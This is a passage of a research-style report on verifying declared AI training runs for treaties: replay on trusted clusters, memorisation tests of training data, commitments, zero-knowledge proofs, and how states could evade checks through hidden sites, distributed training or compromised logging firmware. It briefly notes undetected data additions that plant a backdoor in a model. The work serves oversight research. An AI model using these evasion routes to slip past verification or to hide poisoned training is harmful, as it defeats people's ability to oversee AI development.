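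If the developer supplies the machines, its secrets are safe, but the verifier learns much less. It sees only hashes of the inputs and outputs, and it cannot read the code the machines run. That code could be copying out weights hidden in its input. The input and output of a training segment both run to terabytes, which leaves plenty of room for this.

The verifier could still check the size of each job. Answering a question takes a few kilobytes or megabytes of text and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a training step has to read and write a whole new set of weights. Limiting the data and computing each job may use might therefore allow a model to answer questions but prevent large-scale training. This check suits inference-only verification, in which the parties agree that certain chips will run only approved models. It cannot show which data a declared training run used, or whether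 the developer followed the declared method.

### Three clusters that check each other

*A system overview* proposes putting at least three small clusters in the developer's data centre, each cut off from the outside world, to avoid choosing one owner. The developer, the verifier and a third party would each trust a different cluster. The clusters' hardware and software should come from different suppliers, so that a single flaw does not affect them all. Each cluster would receive the same records and repeat the same work, and no result would leave until all of them agreed.

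This arrangement depends heavily on exact replay. Three clusters with different chips would each get slightly different weights, and the parties could not easily tell rounding differences from sabotage. Reporting only pass or fail hides those differences only if no result falls close to the threshold ε.

The clusters also need powerful AI chips, which have complicated software and may contain hidden flaws. *A system overview* therefore separates the replay from the decision. A small, simple computer that one party trusts sends the inputs to an untrusted AI chip but withholds the developer's declared result. The chip returns its own result, and the simple computer compares the two. A compromised chip cannot just repeat the declared result because it does not have it. This protection would fail if the developer had hidden the result in the inputs, so the verifier would still need to inspect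 the code.

As with network taps, a failed replay leads to an investigation before anyone decides what it means politically. If the clusters disagree, no result is released, and the disagreement is also investigated.

A verifier could leak secret information by making its own cluster fail on purpose. Each failure could send out one bit, because people outside would see that no result had appeared. The parties would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before treating them as suspicious.

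## Checking that the declared training data was the data used

If a treaty forbids training on code for breaking into computer systems, and a developer adds some to five of a run's thousand segments, ten random replays have only about a 5% chance of including one of those five. Even if the replayed segments match, the verifier does not know what the declared batches contain, because replay repeats the arithmetic without anyone reading the text. A match also does not rule out that different data led to the same weights.

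Governments might ban training on a subject, limit the total amount of training data, or require a minimum amount of safety training. The verifier has to test for both omitted and falsely declared data, because a developer who breaks a ban will leave data out of its declaration, and one who does too little safety training will declare data it never used.

### The Proof-of-Training-Data problem

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formally defined the problem of checking declared training data, a few months after Shavit's governance proposal. A developer trains on an ordered dataset D\*, gets the weights W\*, and then declares a dataset D. A Proof-of-Training-Data protocol must accept an honest declaration with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below one half. It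 must hold against any developer with a feasible amount of computing, even one who uses more computing for the forgery than for the training. Unlike Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript, it does not have to verify the training settings.

Choi and colleagues offer a set of heuristic tests but do not claim that these meet this definition. They assume that the verifier may see the data and weights and will keep them secret. The tests are meant to catch false reports about a substantial share of the data. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that takes much less computation than the training run will almost certainly miss a declaration that is wrong about only a few data points.

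### What a model remembers

Training makes a model slightly better at predicting the exact text it has just read than similar text it has never read. Choi and colleagues use this to test whether a checkpoint really came from the declared data. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average loss on unseen text stays at 3.0, while the loss on one declared passage is 3.0 before a segment and 2.8 after it. M has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model read the passage during that segment. If M does not rise for a sample of the declared passages, the developer probably did not use them there.

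Choi and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. On average, M for a piece of text was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then fell. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of their training data. Among Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, the effect was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and in the smallest model it had almost disappeared by the last 18 checkpoints.

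Checking 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the computing used for training. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 12 days on the 1,000-chip cluster assumed earlier. Replaying a single segment of 1,000 steps would take the same cluster 9 days, so for a few more days of computing the verifier gets some evidence about every segment. But these experiments covered only language models, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 400 times as many weights as the largest of them.

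### Fixing the data and its order in advance

A forger can design a batch of data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or get a similar result by rearranging ordinary data. Either way, the forger has to know the weights at that point in training. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, ∘ joins the hashes, and r is a short number the developer may choose so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Public random generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character of one document, it gets a different seed, different starting weights and a new order, so training never reaches the weights for which it designed the batch.

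The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes and then use the memorisation test to check that the developer followed the order. For each segment, it samples passages that should have been in it and counts how many show a larger rise in M than the median passage in the whole dataset. If the order were wrong, about half would, and the probability of at least 70 out of 100 doing so would be about 1 in 25,000.

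To reveal only part of the dataset, the developer can use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. The verifier receives the root before training starts. To prove later that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer supplies the document and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) puts the number of neighbouring hashes at log₂(n) for n documents. With a billion documents, each proof would need 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. The developer can prove a whole batch by repeating this for each document in it.

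Later schemes combine the tree with a fixed order for the training data. *OVIG* (2026) puts the roots of the dataset and the starting model on a blockchain before training, so that the trainer and the committee checking the run can both work out the batch schedule. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each hash also covers the document's source and licence, and a record of how the developer processed it. The trainer can prove that it kept within a quota for each type of data without revealing which examples it used. A treaty could use such quotas to cap the share of biology data, for example, but someone would still have to check that the developer had categorised each document correctly.

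Shavit would also have the chips' firmware log a hash of the commitment, which would prove that the commitment came before any later weight snapshot. The commitment would still show only which data the developer promised to use. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold training data, suggests using proof-of-learning to check whether a developer trained on privately collected data before training on the trust's data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes zero-knowledge systems that prove each update used the committed data.

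### Which false reports the tests detect

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false report on GPT-2:

| False report | What they did | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints | Blended the fifth checkpoint with a later one in changing proportions | No sign that the model had read the declared data |
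| Hiding extra data | Added 50% more web text, or 5% more text from the code site GitHub, to one segment | A jump in the weights, confirmed by replay |
| Claiming unused data | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Too many declared passages that the model did not remember |

The verifier can also estimate the largest share of the declared data that could have been skipped. It finds the 10th percentile of the rise in M across unseen passages, then measures what share of declared passages fall below that value. If 2% do, at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the declared data can be missing. In an honest run the estimate was close to zero, except for the smallest Pythia model, where it was too loose to be useful. A high estimate does not prove that data are missing, so the verifier would replay the segment to check.

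Extra data are harder to find. The memorisation test did not detect them, because the verifier can test only the passages it knows about. The verifier has to pick segments for replay by the size of their weight changes, and a developer can disguise that size by removing some declared data for every piece of forbidden data it adds. The estimate of missing data therefore matters for bans as well as for minimum requirements. A developer that adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments will probably escape detection.

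Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or the small additions of data that plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input), which are among the most worrying cases. A developer might also shrink a suspicious weight change by briefly using a lower learning rate than it declared, or combine several forgeries that the tests can detect only when each is used alone. Choi and colleagues present the tests as a first proposal for others to attack and improve.

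### Recording every step

The most substantial follow-up is *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), whose software is designed to make machine-learning research easier to trust. At every training step, it records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after the step. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The software waits until it has recorded a step's result before deciding at random whether to replay the step, and it replays about 1% of steps.

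A developer who falsifies 300 steps therefore has about a 95% chance of being caught, whether it added, removed or replaced data. With ten false steps, the chance is about 10%. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any change large enough to poison a model, based on the poisoning rates found in earlier research. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They also found the memorisation test unreliable for added data. Choi and colleagues had said the same, and had paired the test with replay for that reason.

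A verifier can use the records to check whether the developer used a particular passage. The software stores a hash of every stretch of tokens above a minimum length, so the verifier can hash the passage and search the records for a match. This addresses the question of how to show that a developer did not use a given text, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as a gap. But a hash matches only exact copies, so the search would miss a paraphrase or translation.

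The scheme also relies on a program that runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program, which they protect by making its code hard to read. That may be reasonable for researchers submitting results to a public leaderboard, but a state with its own hackers and full control of the hardware would have far more time and reason to break the program's protection. The largest tests used only two GPUs. The frequent records, which a verifier could check on a trusted cluster, are probably the more useful part of the scheme for a treaty.

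### Screening data without reading it

Once the verifier has good evidence that the declared data were the data used, it has to find out whether they break the rules. Shavit would use the trusted cluster for this too, to run an agreed program that searches the data.

Baker and colleagues describe several things such a program could do:

- **Compare statistics.** It could check whether words or symbols occur about as often as they normally do in data of the declared type.
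- **Trace the source.** The developer could show where a random sample came from, by giving its position in a large public dataset, naming the company that supplied it, or producing the program that generated it.
- **Test it on another model.** If an existing model predicts the data unusually badly, the data differ from what that model learned from.
- **Ask a model to read it.** A capable AI model could look for forbidden content or signs of manipulation.

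All of these checks can go wrong. Unusual statistics may come from a rare language or a new training method. A developer might disguise biological sequences as something else, and a model reading the data might not recognise them. Someone could also plant a hidden message in a public dataset before the developer uses it. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing only public datasets above a certain age, so that planting a message would take too long to be useful, but developers then couldn't use recent text.

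The verifier can save compute by screening a random sample of the data, but this works only if forbidden content is common enough to appear in the sample. A sample of 100,000 documents will almost certainly include some if one document in 10,000 is forbidden, but has only about a 1% chance of including any if one in ten million is. A ban on rare material would therefore require running a filter that uses little compute over the whole dataset, then checking the documents it flags more closely.

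The parties also have to decide who may see the screening program. A developer who knows exactly what it searches for can disguise the data, but if the program is secret, the developer has reason to fear that it searches for trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a trusted cluster could keep both the verifier's tests and the developer's data private. The parties would still have to agree on what the results may contain. A single pass or fail reveals little, but a verifier who could run thousands of secret tests could learn a great deal from the results, so the parties would probably need to limit the number of tests.

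Baker and colleagues suggest storing the records securely and screening them again when methods improve. A developer who expects to fool today's tests would then have to worry about being caught by better tests five years later.

### Data that does not exist before training

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers depend on the weights at that moment, so nobody can list them before training starts. Shavit wrote that it was "not obvious" how to extend advance commitments to this case. Choi and colleagues exclude online reinforcement learning from their protocol, along with methods that train several models together.

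Random ordering protects the verifier only because the developer must commit to its data before it knows the weights. In reinforcement learning, the developer knows the current weights when it produces the next batch, so it could add examples designed to push those weights in a particular direction.

Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrive in large blocks. The developer derives a new seed from each block, uses it to set the order of the data in that block, and trains on the block before seeing the next one. Each block must be large enough that the developer cannot try every order until one suits it. This would limit the developer's control over the order, but it could still choose which answers to put in the block.

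The verifier could also load a checkpoint and have the model write a sample of the answers again. To make this possible, the developer would commit to the questions, the scoring program and the random seeds before training. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar, that the verifier might check that a developer did not generate its data in a way that helps a forgery. Nobody has tested this kind of replay on a large run. It would probably have to be exact, because one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. If the model learns by using websites or other outside systems, the developer would also have to record those systems' replies, and the verifier would need a way to confirm that the replies were genuine.

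A limit on reinforcement learning itself would be harder to enforce. A developer could have a model write millions of answers, keep the ones that scored well, and declare them as ordinary text. Training on that text would follow the declared method, and every replayed segment would match. To detect this, the verifier would have to investigate where the text came from and account for the computing used to write and score the discarded answers.

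## How a state could try to cheat, and what the proposals answer

Replay tests only what a developer has declared. A state that means to break a treaty therefore has an incentive to leave its forbidden run out of the declaration, or to tamper with the records that inspectors compare with the declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) groups the ways to cheat into three problems: monitored chips might do forbidden work, new chips might never reach a monitored site, and existing chips might stay hidden. It also compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include rerunning declared workloads. Overall, the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones.

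### Why a state is harder to check than a company

A state has to hide a violation only from foreigners, whereas a company has to hide one from its own government, which can order it to keep records and prosecute its managers. The state also controls the police, the electricity grid and the airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that surveillance aircraft need access to the airspace, and that searching electricity records for hidden data centres requires the utilities' cooperation. Satellites need no permission, but they show only the outside of a building.

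A state could also try to silence whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues cite as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. After three people reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds, the bank paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million. But Wasil and colleagues warn that rewards may not be enough against a determined state, which might physically or digitally block its employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, so that employees don't have to make contact themselves.

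A state can also give orders to several companies at once, including chipmakers. For now, the supply chain limits what it could gain from this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the fast memory these chips need. They think no state could build a secret plant for frontier AI chips today, and expect this to hold for some years. If less powerful chips became enough for a violation, a secret plant would become more practical.

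### Hidden chips and data centres

Replay cannot help here, so some other layer has to find the chips, and the smaller the site, the harder this is.

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. One open-source program for analysing satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most undisguised sites of 10,000 chips or more. That conclusion rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

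A state could disguise a data center to make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to generate the power in secret. Scher and Thiergart think that spies, leaks and interviews could start to help expose such a site within a year. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody has established whether underwater sites could reach the scale of frontier training, or seriously studied how easy they would be to detect.

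Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on what a state could hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to small, legitimate owners.

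According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures plan in *AI 2040* would have states declare about 99% of the world's AI computing and fit monitoring equipment to it. AI Futures estimates that states might keep the unmonitored share of the world's computing as low as 0.1%, but this is the optimistic end of its 80% confidence range. The next table is a new calculation of what these hidden amounts would allow, assuming H100 chips at half their rated speed, all working on one run.

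| Hidden chips | Basis for the number | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for a frontier run of 4 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Smallest site that satellites reliably reveal | 23 days | 2.5 years |
| 20,000 | 0.1% of the world's chips | 12 days | 15 months |
| 100,000 | Top of the range that nobody can rule out | 2 days | 3 months |
| 200,000 | 1% of the world's chips | 1 day | 7 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | Chips unaccounted for | 6 hours | 9 days |

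Even the smallest of these pools could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations within a month. How much that matters depends on what the treaty lets everyone else do. AI Futures argues that computing power drives progress, so a covert project with far fewer chips would advance more slowly than the monitored companies. But its plan also has those companies publish their research, which would give the covert project every new algorithm. If the treaty instead stopped all large training runs, a hidden project of 20,000 chips might have no competition.

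The designers of replay and tap schemes mostly leave the problem of secret data centres to others. One objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online draft of a verification system, was that the system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The draft's author agreed, called this a "very important, upstream problem", and thought the solutions were more political than technical. AI Futures, in *additional research for plan a*, expects that further work could identify more ways to prevent, deter or detect covert projects.

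### Real runs under a false description

A state may admit that its chips trained a model but lie about the data, the method or the amount of computing. Replay was invented to catch this kind of cheating. A spoofed transcript would have to pass replay, the checks on data and the comparison with chip logs or taps.

Without being caught, a state could still lie about a small part of the run or hide work within the margin of error of compute accounting (5,000 chips in the earlier example of a company with 100,000). Shavit's inspections are not guaranteed to find runs of less than twice the limit, but he argues that these may matter little because a model's error falls slowly as training compute grows.

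Where doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten would make owners turn the chips off, as MIRI's draft treaty does. On this view, replay is valuable mainly because it allows legitimate work to continue. A state that expected replay to clear its data centres of suspicion would also find it easier to sign the treaty.

### Compromised logging hardware or firmware

Replay alone cannot detect a corrupt log. If a chip logs a harmless model while training a forbidden one, the verifier replays a genuine transcript for the harmless model and finds nothing wrong, and if the chip logs nothing, the verifier has no snapshot to test.

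Inspectors might find chips that someone has opened and altered. They have little chance of finding a back door that the chipmaker built in, because the chip would show no damage. If every chip of that model had the back door, inspecting more of them would not help, and the state's entire stock of the model could be compromised without inspectors detecting it.

The countermeasure is evidence from outside the chip. A power meter would still show that the chips had been busy, and a network tap would still record the data they exchanged. Unless the state had compromised these devices too, they would reduce the compute left unaccounted for from the whole stock to the margin of error in compute accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as an open question whether outside measurements can cover every chip that lacks its own security.

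### One run divided among several firms

Suppose a run of 10²⁵ operations occupies 3,820 chips for a month, all in one company that owns 100,000. By Shavit's formula, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding the run if they examine about 60 of the company's chips. If the government spreads the run over ten companies of the same size, inspectors who audit only one of them must examine more than 600 chips for the same chance. Auditing all ten as a single pool also takes about 600 inspections, or about 60 per company. Shavit thinks monitoring the whole world this way would be practical only for the largest runs.

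A developer might also present one long run as several short ones, each under the limit. Replay can detect this if the verifier requires transcripts for small runs and checks their starting weights.

Runs spread across several sites are more complicated because the sites have to combine their results from time to time, which changes each site's weights. Replaying only one site's declared batches would not reproduce those changes, so declared sites would also have to declare what they received from one another. A commenter on *A system overview* suggested allowing such runs if every site is monitored and the hashes of data leaving one site match the hashes of data arriving at the next. The larger danger is a run spread across sites that are each too small to have to be declared.

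### Training with little communication between sites

In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary with the others, so ordinary internet connections can carry the traffic. Satellite searches and limits on networking both depend on the assumption that large training runs need large buildings, and this method undermines that assumption.

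Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated what a well-funded developer could do with many sites, each below the limit of 16 H100 chips at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. Rahman, who works at MIRI, assumed household internet speeds and up to two years of training:

| Limit on training compute | Where it appears | Hardware needed to exceed it |
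|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's draft treaty | 1.6 million dollars |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | 31 million dollars |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's law SB 53 | 3.8 billion dollars |

The EU figure is about three times the cost of training in one place. Small sites also have too little memory to train a model of the best size, so the model is worse than the amount of computing suggests. Rahman calculates that the run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data centre.

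The estimates for the larger runs are extrapolations, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to models with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman considers the overall finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ very uncertain. He also assumed that the developer had enough good data and could keep the project secret for a long time, although he found that six months would be enough to pass the limits.

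If a state scattered a training run across undeclared sites, replay would have nothing to test. Rahman also expects limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic to fail. He recommends tracking chips, which works better against a scattered run because such a run needs more chips. He would combine this with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and would require registration of clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power.

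*Verification for International AI Governance* had already assumed that training across many sites would lose little efficiency, and concluded that rules would have to cover small data centres too. It judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could do so after about five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical signs of frontier training could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to fail first at hidden sites, because better algorithms and chips keep shrinking the site needed for a violation.

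### Open withdrawal

A state might follow the rules for years, learn all it can, and then leave. Inspectors would have no false declaration to detect. They would know at once that they had lost access, but replay could not show what the state did afterwards, and all of its chips would be outside verification. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million chips to owners in China. On the same assumptions as before, a tenth of them could complete a frontier run in under three months.

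Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This helps against a state that stays in the treaty and obstructs inspectors. But the threat of exposure does not deter a state that has decided to leave, because it is no longer trying to cheat in secret.

Other measures could reduce or delay what a state gains by leaving the treaty. If the treaty limited the connections between chips, the state would first have to rebuild its networks. Under AI Futures's plan, each side's newest computers would be located where the other side could reach them, so a state that broke the agreement could expect to lose them.

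Inspectors can also try to find a forbidden run before it ends, because Shavit notes that anyone can copy a finished model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. He suggests sampling chips continuously and setting the detection limit at a fraction of the actual limit. Detecting runs at a tenth of the limit would take about ten times as many inspections.

Friedman objects that monitoring can show whether a state is keeping an agreement but cannot give the state a reason to stay in it as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this, since they end their analysis at the point where inspectors detect a violation and leave the response to others.

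## Replay compared with zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution

Replay on a trusted cluster puts the developer's model and data on machines that a rival has helped to build or guard. Two other methods would leave those secrets on the developer's own machines. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer sends the verifier a short mathematical proof that it performed a declared calculation. With trusted execution, the chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran.

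With each method, the verifier must trust something different. Replay depends on the cluster that re-executes the run. A proof depends on mathematics, including the assumption that nobody can break certain codes in a reasonable time, and on the circuit, the set of equations that describes the calculation. If the circuit leaves something out, a false claim can pass. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports an example in zkLLM, a program that proves what a language model computed. The version tested still accepted a proof after the model's weights were changed, because its code did not tie the weights to the claim. Trusted execution depends on the chip's maker, and on the owner not having broken into the chip.

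### How a proof checks a calculation

The developer writes the calculation as a large set of equations between whole numbers. The developer then commits to all the intermediate values and answers randomly chosen questions, which it would be very unlikely to answer correctly if any equation were false. Checking the answers takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

Freivalds' algorithm, a method for checking a matrix multiplication, shows why. Suppose the developer claims that A times B equals C:

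A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The verifier picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and works out B·r = (17, 23), then A·(B·r) = (63, 143). C·r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, C·r would have begun with 65 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes about n² multiplications, while repeating the work takes n³. The numbers in r come from a very large range, so a false C has almost no chance of passing.

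This check works for whole numbers, but AI chips round their results. A·(B·r) and C·r add numbers in different orders, so they round differently, and an honest developer can fail the check. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove the converted version. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, for example, holds only within the tolerances of this conversion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the difference between the converted model and the original when the model is answering questions, but not when it is being trained, because the verifier then wants to know what the chips did.

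### What proofs cost, and how large a model they have covered

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. A training run that costs 100 million dollars would then cost 50 trillion dollars to prove. In 2023, Shavit ruled out proofs of long training runs on billion-weight models as too inefficient.

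The largest demonstrations cover much less than a full run:

| What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A language model processing 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | 5 minutes |
| One step of full training | 10.1 million weights (an image model) | 15 minutes |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it leaves the main model fixed and trains a small add-on. Even so, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that proving one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights took 11,100 times as long as the step itself, or 5,000 times as long with shorter texts. A company has also claimed to prove the answers of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens a second, but only in a blog post without peer review.

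The image model in the last row, from the Kaizen system, is the best guide to full training, but Llama 3.1 405B has 40,000 times as many weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the difficulty of proving training to its length, its often random elements, and the way each step depends on the last.

One way to reduce the computation is to prove something about the finished model instead. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the developer commit to the weights before the verifier chooses the test texts, so that the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof would take 131 seconds, and the verifier could check it in under half a second. The 131 seconds is a sum of separate measurements and estimates for parts of the calculation, not the time of a complete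 proof.

Such a proof could support a rule that a model must fail a test of dangerous knowledge. It would not show how much computing power the developer used or what data it trained the model on, which replay is meant to check.

### A proposal to prove parts of a training run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that the high cost belongs to the existing methods, not to zero-knowledge proofs as such. Their design would work as follows:

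1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of one training step, including the model's layers and number formats.
2. The verifier picks examples at random from the committed dataset. The developer runs one step on them and proves that the step followed the description.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step and link the hashes in a chain.
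4. Network taps or attested network cards record the traffic between servers, as described earlier, to tie the hashes to a run that really took place.
5. The verifier signs the latest part of the chain, so the developer can no longer change it, and only then reveals which step and which numbers it wants to check.
6. The developer loads its saved weights, repeats the chosen step on its own chips, and passes the intermediate results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This software runs a published checking program and proves that the program ran correctly.
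7. The checking program confirms that the results match the earlier hashes, then recalculates a sample of them under the chips' own rounding rules.

The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and can infer the model's rough size and number of layers, but does not see the weights, the data or the rest of the design.

Step 6 is a replay. As in Shavit's design, the developer needs stored checkpoints and must be able to repeat its own work, but here the repetition runs on the developer's machines and the proof replaces the trusted cluster. The repetition must also be exact, not just within the tolerance ε. A rolling store of the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, and the developer would have to keep or regenerate the weights for any older step.

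Exact repetition also makes hardware faults a problem. Chips flip a bit without reporting an error about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of ten million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. An honest developer could fail a check because of one, and a dishonest developer might blame a fault for a deliberate change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how to tell faults from deliberate changes.

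### What the proposal would cost and leave out

Checking only samples within each step cuts the work of proving it by a factor of roughly 100,000. For each large matrix multiplication, the verifier picks 4,605 entries of the result at random. Its chance of missing every false entry is about one in 10²⁰ if 1% of the entries are false, but 63% if only 0.01% are.

The estimated cost to the developer is 2–10% of a $100 million run, mostly for making training exactly repeatable. Hashing is estimated to add 0.5–1.5%, assuming faster software than the version already tried, which added 1.6–3.3%. Ten proofs of full steps and more than 10,000 smaller proofs would add about $326,000.

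A zero-knowledge proof of a full training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about 14,000 dollars, but this estimate may be too low because it assumes that a step processes 2,048 tokens. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would process roughly 150 million tokens in each of 100,000 steps. The 14,000 dollars therefore appears to pay for a proof of a very small part of a real step, and the verifier would need other checks on how the developer combined the rest.

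A limit on total computing would be much cheaper to check. The developer would commit to a maximum number of operations before training, and each proof would add to a running count and fail if the count exceeded that maximum. Most ways of hiding extra computing leave obvious signs. A larger model has weights that do not fit the committed description, and extra steps produce extra network traffic. Seven random checks would have about a 99% chance of catching a developer that trained on twice the declared data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

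Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months if work on the unsolved problems proceeds in parallel. The riskiest of these problems is a proof of backpropagation, the method that calculates the gradients. Nobody has produced one for a language model in the arithmetic the chips use. They would start with a model of a million weights, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if even this proved impossible.

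The design covers dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its weights for every token. It leaves out three kinds of training that large developers now use:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token through a few of many sub-networks, chosen as the model runs. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 work this way. The developer would also have to commit to every choice, and the checking program would have to confirm it.
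- **Reinforcement learning** would need a proof that the committed model wrote the answers it trained on, and that the scoring program or scoring model was the declared one.
- **Training in several data centres** uses links that different companies or countries control, so no single verifier may be able to tap them all.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think these could be added without changing the basic design. They start with pre-training because every later version of a model is built from it. But a treaty that could check only dense models trained in one place would leave out some of the largest models in use, and developers could avoid its checks by changing their methods.

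### Whether sampling makes costly proofs affordable

The large amount of computing each proof takes might not matter if the verifier needs proofs of only a tiny random sample. Suppose a data centre may only answer questions with approved models. If proving a token takes 5 × 10⁵ times as much computing as generating it, an operator that spends 0.1% of its computing on proofs can prove one token in every 500 million. A cheating operator could expect to produce about 500 million false tokens before the verifier sampled one. As text, these would carry only about a gigabyte of hidden data, far too little to smuggle out a large model.

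This argument faces several objections. An answer depends on all the text before it, so proving one token after 10,000 others could take thousands of times more computation. Newer systems reduce this problem by proving a whole answer at once, and an operator could also commit to the values the model stores as it reads. But a false step can hide data in those values as well as in the token. If each false step hid 30 kilobytes, 500 million of them would carry 15 terabytes, enough for several large models. The operator would need to block other ways it could use those data. A mistake in the circuit would also let the operator cheat on every token, however many the verifier sampled.

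The argument is weaker for training because there are far fewer steps than tokens. If a run has 100,000 steps, proving one of them at an overhead of 5 × 10⁵ would take five times as much computing as the whole run. At the overhead of 11,100 measured for LoRA, proving one step would still take 11% of the run's computing, and the verifier would have to check 300 steps for a 95% chance of catching faults that affect 1% of steps. Proofs of training are therefore practical only if the verifier samples inside each step, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, and accepts that it may miss small changes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists as an open question how sampling rates translate into guarantees.

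### Trusted execution and what chips can attest

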